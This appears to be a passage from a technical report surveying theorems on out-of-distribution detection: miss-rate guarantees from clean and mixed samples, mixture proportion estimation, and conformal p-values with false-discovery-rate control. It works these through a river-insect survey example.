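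Biologists will rarely know α exactly. Suppose they run the algorithm with a larger value, α′. The estimated curve then approaches

F′(x) = (α/α′)·F_a(x) + (1 − α/α′)·F_0(x),

which is a blend of the alien and nominal curves. If F_0 is at least as high as F_a everywhere, F′ is too. Any threshold with F′(τ) ≤ q then also has F_a(τ) ≤ q, so the promise on misses survives.

Liu and colleagues call a detector *admissible* if F_0(x) ≥ F_m(x) for every x. When some aliens are present, this means that at every threshold an alien is at least as likely to raise an alarm as a nominal input. They expect most reasonable detectors to meet this condition. Comparing F̂_0 and F̂_m, computed from the two samples, gives a rough check.

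An unknown species that looks more typical than the average known insect would break the condition. Suppose the aliens in the length example are 4 to 5 mm long and make up 10% of the catch. If the team sets α′ = 20% and q = 5%, the threshold is 4.08 mm, and the team misses 8% of the aliens.

For an admissible detector, Corollary 2 extends Theorem 1 to an upper bound α′ on α. The sample size then uses α′ in place of α, so a looser bound requires less data. If α is 1% and the team uses α′ = 10%, it needs 315,000 insects per sample instead of 35 million.

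The price is false alarms, and it can be very high. F′(τ) ≤ q implies that F_0(τ) is at most q/(1 − α/α′), so the false alarm rate is at least 1 − q/(1 − α/α′). This holds even for a perfect detector that scores every alien above every nominal insect. With q = 5%, a true α of 10% and samples large enough for sampling error to be negligible, a perfect detector gives these rates:

| Upper bound α′ | False alarm rate |
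|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0% |
| 11% | 45% |
| 12% | 70% |
| 15% | 85% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 100% | 94% |

To avoid forced false alarms, α′ can be at most α/(1 − q), which is about 5% above the true value in relative terms.

A team that knows nothing about α can set α′ = 1, which is always a valid upper bound. The formula then reduces to F′ = F_m, which does not use the clean sample. The algorithm sets the threshold so that 5% of all mixed inputs score below it, and flags the other 95%. Theorem 1 requires fewer than 900 inputs for this, and the guarantee on missed aliens holds, but flagging a random 95% of the insects would also miss about 5% of the aliens.

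Liu and colleagues suggest getting the bound from domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of some of the test data. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) had proved in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that, without further assumptions, no useful upper bound can be computed from the two samples alone.

### Labelling some of the mixed sample

Inspecting the test data produces labelled aliens, which allow a much simpler guarantee. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) assumes the user has a small set of labelled anomalies. It counts how many of these a threshold misses and uses the binomial distribution to limit the true miss rate. With 59 labelled aliens, the threshold can be the lowest of their scores. If that threshold missed more than 5% of all aliens, the chance that none of the 59 scored below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. So 59 labelled aliens are enough to guarantee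 a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, without any value for α.

At α = 10%, an expert would find 59 aliens by identifying about 590 randomly chosen insects from the net. Theorem 1, with q set to 0, needs 315,000 mixed insects and as many clean ones to give the same guarantee. Measuring α precisely enough to avoid the forced false alarms in the table would take roughly 10,000 identifications, which would turn up about 1,000 aliens. So where an expert can recognise aliens, direct labelling requires far less data. The mixed-sample method is useful where labels are unavailable and α is known precisely from another source.

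*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses labels in a continuing stream. It assumes independent draws from the same kind of mixture. The paper calls an alien classified as nominal a "false positive", which this report calls a miss. The margin of error in its proof shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of aliens seen so far.

### Limiting false alarms with the same data

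Blanchard and colleagues work with the same two samples but put the limit on false alarms and then minimise misses. Their main result is that the best detector for telling nominal inputs from aliens is also the best one for telling nominal from mixed inputs. If h_0, h_a and h_m are the densities of the three groups,

h_m(x)/h_0(x) = (1 − α) + α·h_a(x)/h_0(x).

The two ratios rise and fall together, so they rank inputs in the same order. A team can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate the clean sample from the mixed one and use its output as an anomaly score, without knowing α.

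Such a detector can find aliens that lie in the middle of the nominal range. Suppose all the aliens are 6 to 7 mm long, α is 10%, and nominal insects are still spread evenly from 4 to 8 mm. The ratio is 1.3 between 6 and 7 mm and 0.9 elsewhere. Raising an alarm for lengths between 6 and 7 mm catches every alien, with a false alarm rate of 25%. If the score is length alone, a threshold that misses 5% of the aliens still has a false alarm rate of 49%.

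Blanchard and colleagues prove that the detector's false alarm rate exceeds its limit by at most a small margin, and that its miss rate comes close to the lowest any classifier in the chosen family can achieve under that limit. Both margins shrink as the samples grow, but the one for misses contains a factor of 1/α. The guarantee on misses is relative to the best classifier in the family, so if that classifier misses 60% of the aliens, the trained one may miss slightly more.

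Some theorems about mixed data do not limit missed aliens. *Medix* (2025) selects a subset of an unlabelled mixed sample as nominal, and one of its results limits the share of nominal inputs left out. The subset is as large as the number of nominal inputs in the sample, so an alien takes the place of each nominal input left out. The share left out therefore cannot exceed the ratio of aliens to nominal inputs, which is about 11% when aliens make up α = 10% of the sample. This bound would hold even if every alien were selected as nominal.

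### The assumptions behind the miss-rate guarantee

Theorem 1 holds under five conditions:

- The clean sample contains no aliens.
- All draws are independent.
- Future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample.
- The nominal inputs have the same distribution in both samples.
- The user knows α, or an upper bound on it if the detector is admissible.

The theorem also assumes that the detector is fixed before sampling. Liu and colleagues instead train it on the clean sample, then score each clean input using only the parts of the detector that were not trained on that input. This saves data, but the proof doesn't strictly cover it. A team that wants the theorem to apply exactly can train the detector on separate data.

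A few aliens in the clean sample do not invalidate the guarantee if the detector is admissible, but they raise the false alarm rate, as an α′ that is too high does. With α = 10%, q = 5% and 1% of the clean sample alien, even a perfect detector would have a false alarm rate of at least 44% once the samples are large.

Independence fails when a net catches many insects from a single hatch. If 10,000 insects come from 20 nets and those in each net are nearly identical, the sample may contain little more information than 20 independent insects, but the formula would still use a sample size of 10,000.

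The guarantee applies to aliens as a group, so a threshold that misses 5% of them may miss every member of a species that makes up 4% of the aliens. The guarantee also does not cover a species that first appears after the team collects the mixed sample. It still holds if α changes after the threshold is set, because the miss rate depends only on how aliens score.

The condition on nominal inputs is easy to violate. The classifier's clean data contain the same number of specimens of each taxon, but some taxa are more common than others in a river. If the common taxa tend to score higher than the rare ones, the clean sample gives the wrong F_0 for the net.

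Drift between the two samples has the same effect, and the formula multiplies the error in F_0 by (1 − α)/α, which is 9 at α = 10%. Suppose the nominal insects in the length example have grown by 0.04 mm since the team collected the clean sample. F_0 is then wrong by one percentage point and F̂_a by nine. The algorithm sets the threshold at 6.56 mm instead of 6.2 mm, and the miss rate is 14% instead of 5%. If the insects are 0.04 mm shorter, the threshold falls below 4 mm and almost every insect raises an alarm. Drift that begins after the team sets the threshold changes only the false alarm rate.

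*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) constructs two situations with identical unlabelled data. In one, the nominal inputs have drifted and there are no aliens. In the other, the nominal inputs are unchanged and aliens fall exactly where the most unusual nominal inputs do. A method without labels must behave the same way in both, and more mixed data would not reveal which situation holds.

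Finally, an adversary can violate the condition on future aliens by studying the detector and sending inputs unlike those in the mixed sample. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed alien distribution appropriate for an insect survey but write that in adversarial settings "a PAC-style guarantee does not make sense".

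## Theorems on estimating the alien fraction

Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs a value for α, and a value only slightly too high causes many false alarms. Surveys rarely provide one, so a team would want to estimate α from the same clean and mixed samples. This is a case of *mixture proportion estimation*, which means estimating one component's share of a mixture from a sample of the mixture and a sample of that component. Here the known component is the nominal inputs, whose share is 1 − α.

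### Why several fractions fit the same data

Suppose a team sorts insects into three size classes, and that both samples are large enough to ignore chance. Of the clean insects, 50% are small, 30% medium and 20% large. A catch of 10,000 has 4,200 small, 3,000 medium and 2,800 large insects. If α is 20%, the 8,000 nominal insects include 4,000 small ones, so the other 200 small insects are aliens. Other values of α work just as well:

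| Alien fraction α | Small aliens | Medium aliens | Large aliens | Miss rate if only large insects raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0 | 480 | 1,120 | 30% |
| 20% | 200 | 600 | 1,200 | 40% |
| 40% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 60% |
| 100% | 4,200 | 3,000 | 2,800 | 72% |

Every row adds up to the same catch. An alien fraction of 10% does not fit that catch, because 9,000 nominal insects would include 4,500 small ones and the catch has only 4,200.

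The same thing happens with any distributions. If F_m = (1 − α)·F_0 + α·F_a, then for any γ between 0 and 1 − α,

F_m = (1 − α − γ)·F_0 + (α + γ)·F′, where F′ = (α·F_a + γ·F_0)/(α + γ).

This relabels some nominal inputs as alien, and nobody has seen the aliens, so nothing in the two samples rules it out.

The data do determine the smallest fraction that fits, which Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, call α₀. It depends on the ratio of the mixed density to the nominal density:

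α₀ = 1 − min h_m(x)/h_0(x) = α·(1 − min h_a(x)/h_0(x)).

The minimum is taken over all x where nominal inputs occur. (Strictly, it is an essential infimum, which ignores sets of probability zero.) In the example, h_m/h_0 is 0.84 for small insects, 1 for medium ones and 1.4 for large ones, so α₀ is 16%.

By the second expression, α₀ equals α exactly when the minimum of h_a/h_0 is zero, which means that for some nominal-looking inputs, aliens are vanishingly rare by comparison. Blanchard and colleagues introduced this condition, now known as *irreducibility*. Under it, the alien distribution cannot be written as a mixture that contains some of the nominal distribution. The condition holds whenever some nominal insects have an appearance that no alien has.

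Irreducibility can hold even when the two groups overlap everywhere. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, check it for normal distributions. Suppose nominal scores have a standard deviation of 1. If alien scores have the same standard deviation but a different mean, irreducibility holds, because aliens become increasingly rare relative to nominal insects towards one end of the scale. If alien scores have a standard deviation of 2, it fails. At a true α of 10%, α₀ is then 5.8% when the means are 1 apart, 8.9% when they are 3 apart and 9.9% when they are 5 apart. Aliens from many different species may well have more spread-out scores than the nominal insects, so irreducibility could realistically fail, though this matters mainly for detectors that separate the groups poorly.

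The choice of score also affects α₀, because giving different inputs the same score can lower α₀ but never raise it. For example, a detector that gave small and medium insects the same score would merge their ratios into 0.72/0.80 = 0.90, and α₀ would drop from 16% to 10%.

### What a low estimate does to the threshold

In the length example, nominal insects are spread evenly from 4 to 8 mm and α = 10%. Suppose 80% of the aliens are spread evenly from 6 to 10 mm, and the other 20% have the same length distribution as nominal insects. No amount of length data can distinguish the second group from nominal insects, so α₀ is 8%.

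If the team uses 8% in the algorithm with q = 5%, the estimated alien curve describes only the longer group, and the threshold is 6.2 mm. It misses 5% of the longer group and 55% of the other aliens, or 15% of all aliens instead of 5%. The correct α would have put the threshold at 5 mm, but the false alarm rate would have been 75%. A better detector makes the problem worse. If its scores separated the longer group perfectly from the nominal insects, the threshold would lie above every nominal insect, and the miss rate would be 24%.

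So a guarantee on misses requires an upper bound on α, but even perfect knowledge of both distributions gives only a lower bound.

### Detection without knowing the fraction

The problem does not affect Blanchard and colleagues' detector, which learns to separate clean inputs from mixed ones while limiting false alarms. They call this setting *semi-supervised novelty detection*. The underlying task, minimising one kind of error while keeping the other below a limit, is *Neyman-Pearson classification*.

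If r is a detector's false alarm rate, m its miss rate and A the share of *mixed* inputs that raise no alarm, then

A = (1 − α)·(1 − r) + α·m.

For a fixed r, the detector with the smallest A therefore also has the smallest m, as long as α isn't zero.

The factor of 1/α in their guarantee on misses follows from this equation. If a trained detector's A is higher than the best possible by d and its false alarm rate exceeds the limit by e, its miss rate exceeds the best by at most (d + (1 − α)·e)/α. When d and e are both one percentage point, this bound is 19 points at α = 10% and 199 points at α = 1%. The second bound guarantees nothing, because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%.

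The method finds a good detector but does not give its miss rate. The team can measure A and r, but also needs α to calculate it. In the size example, the rule that flags large insects has r = 20% and A = 72% in every row of the table, but its miss rate ranges from 30% to 72%.

The usual alternative is to raise an alarm wherever the nominal density is low. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is optimal only if the aliens are spread evenly over the region where nominal data occur. But it still works to some extent when the mixed sample contains no aliens, whereas a classifier trained to separate the nominal and mixed samples then does no better than chance, because their distributions are identical. They therefore propose adding a few artificial, evenly spread points to the mixed sample. These points turn the classifier into a density rule if there are no real aliens, and any real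 aliens outweigh them as the sample grows.

### A lower bound, but no upper bound

Since m cannot be negative, the equation for A also gives α ≥ 1 − A/(1 − r) for every detector. To allow for chance, Blanchard and colleagues add a margin to the measured A and subtract one from the measured 1 − r. In the size example, with 10,000 insects in each sample and a detector that accepts only small insects, a margin of 1.5 percentage points gives 1 − 0.435/0.485, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at least about 10% of the insects are alien. If the bound is above zero, the catch almost certainly contains alien insects. The bound needs no assumption about irreducibility, because a lower bound on α₀ is also one on α.

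They also prove that no comparable upper bound exists. An upper bound that always equals 100% is valid but useless, so the theorem covers only non-trivial bounds, meaning those that fall below 100% more often than their permitted failure rate for at least one pair of rivers and samples. No non-trivial bound is valid for all distributions.

The proof constructs a second river that looks like the first. Suppose a 95% upper bound comes out below 100% in 20% of surveys of a river with α = 10%, where nominal insects are 4 to 8 mm long and aliens 6 to 10 mm. In the second river every insect is alien, and lengths have the same distribution as in the first river's whole catch, except that none falls between 5 and 5.00001 mm. A catch of 10,000 insects from the first river has only about a 2% chance of including an insect in that strip. Otherwise the two rivers produce the same catches, and the clean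 sample is the same for both. The bound therefore also comes out below 100% in at least 18% of surveys of the second river, where α is 100%. This is a contradiction, because a 95% upper bound can fall below the true α in at most 5% of surveys. If the bound came out below 100% in only 6% of surveys of the first river, a narrower strip would give the same contradiction.

The second river satisfies irreducibility because the strip contains nominal insects but no aliens. Under irreducibility, α is well defined and could be determined from an unlimited sample, but a finite sample can't give an upper bound on it.

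The same construction rules out a rate of convergence that holds for all distributions. For any estimator and any sample sizes, there are distributions on which its average error is at least one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. Blanchard and colleagues construct an estimator that converges to α₀ on every pair of distributions, but no sample size guarantees a small error on all pairs.

The exception is when the set of possible inputs is finite. With three size classes, there is no narrow strip of sizes that the samples could miss, and 10,000 insects in each sample are enough to show that α₀ is at most about 21%. This bounds α only if irreducibility holds. Irreducibility fails in the second row of the table, where α is 20%, and the catch does not rule out the fourth row.

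### How the main estimators work

The standard estimators all aim at α₀, by different routes to the smallest ratio of mixed to nominal density.

**The slope of the ROC curve.** Lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more of both samples. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of the mixed sample flagged against the share of the clean sample flagged, and it ends where everything is flagged. Just before that end, the detector accepts only the most typical nominal inputs, and the slope is the share of the mixed sample still accepted divided by the share of the clean sample still accepted. For the best possible detector, this slope is 1 − α₀. In the size example, the last stretch runs from 50% of clean and 58% of mixed insects to 100% of both, so its slope is 42/50 = 0.84.

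With real samples, few inputs remain near the end of the curve, so the slope there is noisy. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2010 estimator adds error margins to both shares and takes the smallest ratio over larger and larger families of regions. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues prove that its error shrinks at the rate √(log n/n) if some part of the nominal support lies outside the alien support and the families include a region that contains nominal inputs and no aliens. The margins lower the estimate of α, so with high probability it is below α₀. Searching all these regions is impractical, so people use the curve of one trained classifier instead.

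**Kernel embedding.** In *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) test each candidate fraction by subtracting the corresponding nominal share from the mixed sample and checking whether the remainder could be a probability distribution. In the size example, a candidate of 10% fails because the remainder would contain minus 300 small insects. To apply the test to photographs, they represent each distribution as a point in a space of functions, using a kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. They then compute the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution, which is a standard optimisation problem. The distance is zero for candidates of α₀ or more and grows as the candidate falls below α₀. One version of the estimator stops where the distance exceeds a threshold, and the other stops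 where the slope of the distance exceeds one.

The convergence rate depends on a condition called separability, which requires a smooth function whose average over the aliens equals its minimum and whose average over the nominal inputs is higher by some margin. Under this condition, the error shrinks as 1/√n. If the average over the aliens is only close to the minimum, a fixed error remains however large the samples are. The constants are large. At α = 10%, with a margin of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the theorem for the first version requires more than 250,000 inputs in each sample.

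Separability extends the older *anchor set* condition, which requires a region that contains at least a given share of the nominal inputs and no aliens. In the insect example, this region would be a set of photographs that could not show an unknown species.

**The distance to a valid curve.** Patra and Sen work with one number per input, such as an anomaly score, and assume the nominal curve F_0 is known. For each candidate fraction, they calculate the alien curve from the formula in Liu and colleagues' algorithm. They then find the closest curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1, and multiply the distance between the two curves by the candidate fraction. The estimate is the smallest candidate for which this product is at most c/√n, where c grows very slowly with n. They recommend c = 0.1·log log n. With 10,000 insects in the size example and no sampling noise, the estimate would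 be 15.3% instead of 16%.

Patra and Sen prove that the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n and that, for large samples, the estimate is always below α₀. They need no anchor set because their guarantee covers only α₀. They also cite a result by Nguyen and Matias for cases where the alien density reaches zero only at isolated points. In these cases, an estimator with an error of order 1/√n, if one exists, cannot have a finite variance in the limit.

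**Best-bin estimation.** Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021, *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*) start from a classifier trained to separate clean from mixed inputs. They use it to score fresh data from both samples, with higher scores for inputs more typical of the clean sample. For each cut-off, they compute the share of mixed inputs and the share of clean inputs that score at or above it. The mixed share divided by the clean share estimates 1 − α₀ if the group at or above the cut-off (the "bin") contains no aliens.

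A stricter cut-off makes a pure bin more likely but leaves fewer inputs in it. If a bin holds 10 of 10,000 clean insects and 4 mixed ones, its ratio of 0.4 may be mere chance. The method therefore picks the cut-off that minimises the ratio plus a penalty, which is roughly

(1/q)·(√(log(4/δ)/(2n_m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_0))),

where q is the share of clean inputs in the bin. With 10,000 insects per sample and δ = 5%, the penalty is 0.06 for a bin with half the clean insects and 30 for the bin with ten. Any aliens in the chosen bin raise the ratio and lower the estimate of α.

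Training a classifier first also allows simpler methods to be used on images. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) passes the classifier's outputs to estimators designed for one-dimensional data, and proves that two such combinations converge. In principle this loses little, because an ideal classifier of this kind ranks inputs by h_m/h_0 and so preserves the minimum. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) estimates the share of each known class separately and assigns the remainder to the unseen class, which also allows the known classes to change in frequency.

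### Estimation without irreducibility

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes applications in which irreducibility fails. One is the search for nuclear material, where the clean sample is the energy spectrum of caesium-137, measured in a laboratory, and the mixed sample is a field measurement that also contains background radiation. Background radiation covers all the energies that caesium emits and more, so no energy is unique to caesium.

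Their remedy uses outside knowledge about some region B of the nominal inputs. Let s be the highest probability, for any input in B, that a mixed input with that appearance is nominal. Then

1 − α = s · min h_m(x)/h_0(x), with the minimum over B.

Under irreducibility, s is 1 when B covers all nominal inputs, and the formula gives α₀ as before. In the size example with α = 20%, let B be the set of small insects. Of the 4,200 small insects in the catch, 4,000 are nominal, so s is 95.2%, and 0.952 × 0.84 = 0.80. The estimate is then 1 − 0.80 = 20%, which is correct, while the other estimators would give 16%.

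Existing estimators search all inputs rather than a chosen region, so Zhu and colleagues turn the formula into a resampling method, SuMPE:

1. Choose an acceptance probability for every input, equal to s in B and 1 elsewhere.
2. Keep each mixed input with that probability and discard the rest.
3. Record the share c of mixed inputs kept.
4. Run any standard estimator on the clean sample and the kept inputs to get a nominal share.
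5. Multiply that share by c.

In the example, step 2 discards about 200 of the 4,200 small insects and keeps 9,800 insects. Small insects are now 40.8% of the mixed sample and still 50% of the clean one, a ratio of 0.816. Multiplying by c = 0.98 gives 0.80 again. Step 2 discards small insects at random rather than picking out the 200 small aliens, but because it discards the right number, the kept sample has the same size distribution as one in which no small insect is alien, and irreducibility holds for that distribution. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the rate √(log n/n) when the acceptance probabilities are right and the smallest ratio is attained on some region.

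If the probabilities are too high, the estimate lies between α₀ and α, so the method is no worse than ignoring the problem. For example, assuming that 97.6% of the small insects are kept gives an estimate of 18%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a safety property, which it is for reducing bias. For a guarantee on misses, probabilities that are too low are more useful because they give a valid upper bound on α. Assuming that only 90% are kept gives a bound of 24%, but to know that 90% is too low, someone has to identify a random selection of the small insects in the net.

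In the nuclear case, physicists can estimate a minimum background level at some energies, which yields acceptance probabilities that are not too low. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge has to come from each application separately. For unknown insects, labels seem to be the only likely source.

Zhu and colleagues also examine an earlier method by Yao and colleagues (2022), which needs no outside knowledge. It adds the 10% of mixed inputs that look most nominal to the clean sample, then runs a standard estimator. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this method always lowers the estimated nominal share. In the size example, the estimate of α becomes about 23% whether the true value is 16%, 20% or 40%. This is too high in the first two cases and too low in the third, and it is impossible to tell from the data which case applies.

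### Other assumptions about the aliens

Later papers replace irreducibility with a different assumption. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) assumes that two features are independent within a class. Suppose wing length and colour are independent among the aliens. For each candidate α, a team can subtract the nominal share from the mixed sample and calculate the covariance of the two features in the remainder. The covariance is zero at the true α but not at most other values, because the remainder then contains too many or too few nominal insects, which differ from the aliens in both features. Setting the covariance to zero gives a quadratic equation in α, which may have two solutions, so the team may need a second set of measurements to choose between them.

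For large samples, the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, with an error of order 1/√n. This gives a confidence interval with an upper limit, which the 2010 theorem shows is impossible for methods that make no assumptions. Hirose and colleagues also construct a test of the independence assumption that uses only unlabelled data. With a clean nominal sample, however, the features must be independent among the aliens. Aliens from several species will usually violate this assumption, since a species with longer wings may also be darker.

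In *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) replace the clean sample with several mixed samples that have different proportions, such as catches from several rivers. They note that a team can check on held-out data whether a reconstructed group has independent features, but cannot in general verify the irreducibility assumption, because it concerns a group and a proportion that nobody observes.

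Another approach restricts the shape of the density ratio. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) shows that α is not identifiable when the ratio is unconstrained, and then imposes a formula on it. With length x as the only feature, one might assume h_a(x)/h_0(x) = exp(a + b·x) with b ≠ 0. Relabelling some nominal insects as alien would turn this ratio into a multiple of itself plus a constant, which no longer has the assumed form, so only one α fits. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) relaxes the formula to a flexible additive one, under which α is still identifiable and statistical inference for it is possible. In these models, aliens can occur everywhere that nominal insects do. The upper limit on α is reliable only if the formula is right for species that nobody has yet identified.

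## Theorems that limit false discoveries with conformal p-values

Conformal methods limit false alarms instead of misses, so they need a clean sample but no value for α. They use clean data to convert any detector's scores into p-values, which then determine which inputs to flag.

### The conformal p-value

Suppose a team trains a detector on part of its clean sample and keeps the other n clean insects as a *calibration sample*. For a new insect with anomaly score s, the conformal p-value is

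p = (1 + number of calibration insects that score s or higher) / (n + 1).

If 30 of 999 calibration insects score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.031. By the rank argument for exchangeable data, a nominal insect's p-value is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.002 or any other multiple of 0.001 up to 1, so P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1, which is what it means for a p-value to be *valid*. The 1 added to the numerator counts the new insect itself. Without it, the p-value would be zero for any insect that outscored the whole calibration sample, as one nominal insect in a thousand does by chance.

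### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, but if aliens are rare, most alarms will still be false. The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 instead picks a cut-off for the whole batch, so that the FDR stays below f. For m insects:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with f·k/m, for every k from 1 to m.
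3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Raise an alarm on the k insects with the smallest p-values, or on none if no k qualifies.

Here are the five smallest p-values in a batch of ten insects, with f = 20%. The other five are all above 0.2.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Limit f·k/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
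| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | No |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | No |

The largest k that qualifies is 4, so the procedure flags four insects, including the third, which missed its own limit.

If all ten insects were nominal, about 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 of them would have a p-value of 0.08 or less. Four insects do, so 0.8/4 = 20% is a rough estimate of the share of false alarms. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, write the same estimate in terms of a score threshold τ:

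estimated share of false alarms = (m/(n + 1)) × (1 + calibration insects at or above τ) / (batch insects at or above τ).

The procedure uses the lowest τ at which this estimate is at most f. It needs the whole batch at once, so it does not suit settings where inputs must be decided on one by one.

### Dependence through the calibration sample

The 1995 proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because the team compares every new insect with the same calibration sample. If that sample happens to contain few high-scoring insects, all the new p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues calculate the correlation between the p-values of any two nominal insects as 1/(n + 2).

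For n = 1,000 that is only 0.001, but it can invalidate a test that combines many p-values. Fisher's combination test, for example, checks whether a catch contains any aliens. It computes −2·(ln p₁ + … + ln p_m) and reports aliens if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With independent p-values, it would wrongly flag about 5% of alien-free catches. Bates and colleagues prove that with three test points per calibration point, the rate approaches 20.5% as the samples grow.

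The error exceeds 5% because correlation between the p-values increases the variance of their sum. With 3,000 new insects and 1,000 calibration insects, each p-value has a correlation of 0.001 with about 3,000 others. This adds 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 times the original variance, so the variance is four times as large and the standard deviation doubles. A cut-off meant to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean then lies only 0.82 above it, and a normal variable exceeds that 20.5% of the time. As the number of test points per calibration point grows, the error approaches 50%. For the worst tenth of calibration samples, the error is above 71.7%. Bates and colleagues also give a corrected version of the test that restores the 5% error rate for large samples.

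The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid under the same dependence because a low p-value for one nominal insect never makes the other p-values higher. This property is called *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof. It adds a nominal insect A from the batch to the n calibration insects to make a pool of n + 1. For any other insect B in the batch, C is the number of insects in the pool that score at least as high as B.

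- A is equally likely to have any rank in the pool, whatever scores the pool contains, so A's p-value is independent of C.
- B's p-value is (1 + C)/(n + 1) if A scores lower than B, and C/(n + 1) if A scores higher, because A is then one of the C insects but does not belong to the calibration sample.

If C is fixed and A's p-value rises, A's score falls. When A's score drops below B's, B's p-value rises by 1/(n + 1), and it never falls as A's p-value rises.

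A false alarm in a list of k alarms adds 1/k to the share of false alarms, so it does the most harm when the list is short. Under PRDS, a nominal insect with a very small p-value tends to come with small p-values elsewhere, which makes the list longer. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the 1995 procedure limits the FDR for any PRDS p-values. Bates and colleagues therefore concluded that it limits the FDR for conformal p-values to at most (1 − α)·f.

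Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, prove the result another way and add a lower bound on the FDR. When f·(n + 1)/m is a whole number, the FDR is exactly (1 − α)·f, whatever the detector's quality. Their proof does not require the insects to be independent, only that the calibration insects and the nominal insects in the batch be exchangeable given the aliens. The guarantee would therefore still hold if a camera setting altered the clean and the new photographs in the same way.

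### One team's calibration sample

These guarantees are *marginal*, which means that they average over calibration samples as well as over new insects. A team that keeps reusing one sample needs a stronger guarantee. Bates and colleagues call p-values *calibration-conditional* if, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples,

P(p ≤ t, given the calibration sample) ≤ t for every t at once.

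Their method replaces each conformal p-value i/(n + 1) with a slightly larger number b_i. If a team flags every insect that scores at least as high as the i-th highest-scoring calibration insect, its true false alarm rate behaves exactly like the i-th smallest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The numbers b₁, …, b_n are therefore large enough if, with probability 1 − δ, the i-th smallest random number is at most b_i for every i.

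Massart's inequality gives one such choice, but it adds the same amount to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the smallest p-value would rise from 0.001 to about 0.04, which is useless in a large batch. Bates and colleagues prefer a choice based on the Simes inequality, which keeps small p-values small, raising 0.001 to 0.0046 and 0.025 to about 0.038. They also describe a version that uses simulation to find tighter values for moderately small p-values.

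Given the calibration sample, the new insects' p-values are independent, so the team can use them in any procedure designed for independent p-values, including Fisher's test. The FDR limit then applies to the team's own calibration sample, although the FDR is still an average over the team's future catches.

The same b_i also give an upper bound on the false alarm rate at every score threshold simultaneously, so a team can look at the whole curve before choosing its threshold.

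### Learning the score from the deployment data

A detector trained only on clean insects relies on an assumption about how aliens differ from them. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to separate the clean sample from the mixed one learns this difference from the data. But a team can't simply reuse the clean training insects to compute conformal p-values. A classifier that memorised its training data would give every clean insect a low score and every insect in the catch a high one. All the p-values would be as small as possible, and the team would flag the entire catch.

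*AdaDetect*, the method of Marandon and colleagues, avoids this by shuffling the calibration insects into the catch:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration insects with the catch, without marking which are which.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from this mixture.
4. Use its output as the anomaly score, and compute a conformal p-value for each insect in the catch by comparing it with the calibration part.
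5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

The classifier may depend on the calibration insects and the catch, but not on their order. If a nominal insect in the catch swapped places with a calibration insect, the training data and every insect's score would stay the same. The nominal scores are therefore still exchangeable, which is all the FDR proof requires. The guarantee holds with any such classifier, even one that has learned nothing useful.

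The calibration insects dilute the aliens in the mixture, but an ideal classifier still ranks insects correctly. In the earlier example, nominal insects were spread evenly from 4 to 8 mm, and the aliens, 10% of the catch, lay between 6 and 7 mm. If the team adds as many calibration insects as there are insects in the catch, aliens make up 5% of the mixture. The ratio of the mixture density to the nominal density is then 1.15 between 6 and 7 mm and 0.95 elsewhere, so the ideal score still ranks insects between 6 and 7 mm highest. Marandon and colleagues prove that ranking by this density ratio finds the most aliens among all methods that threshold a score and have the same ratio of expected false alarms to expected alarms.

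The ideal classifier under cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, outputs a number that rises with the ratio. The hinge loss of support vector machines loses this ranking because its ideal output is only a yes or no.

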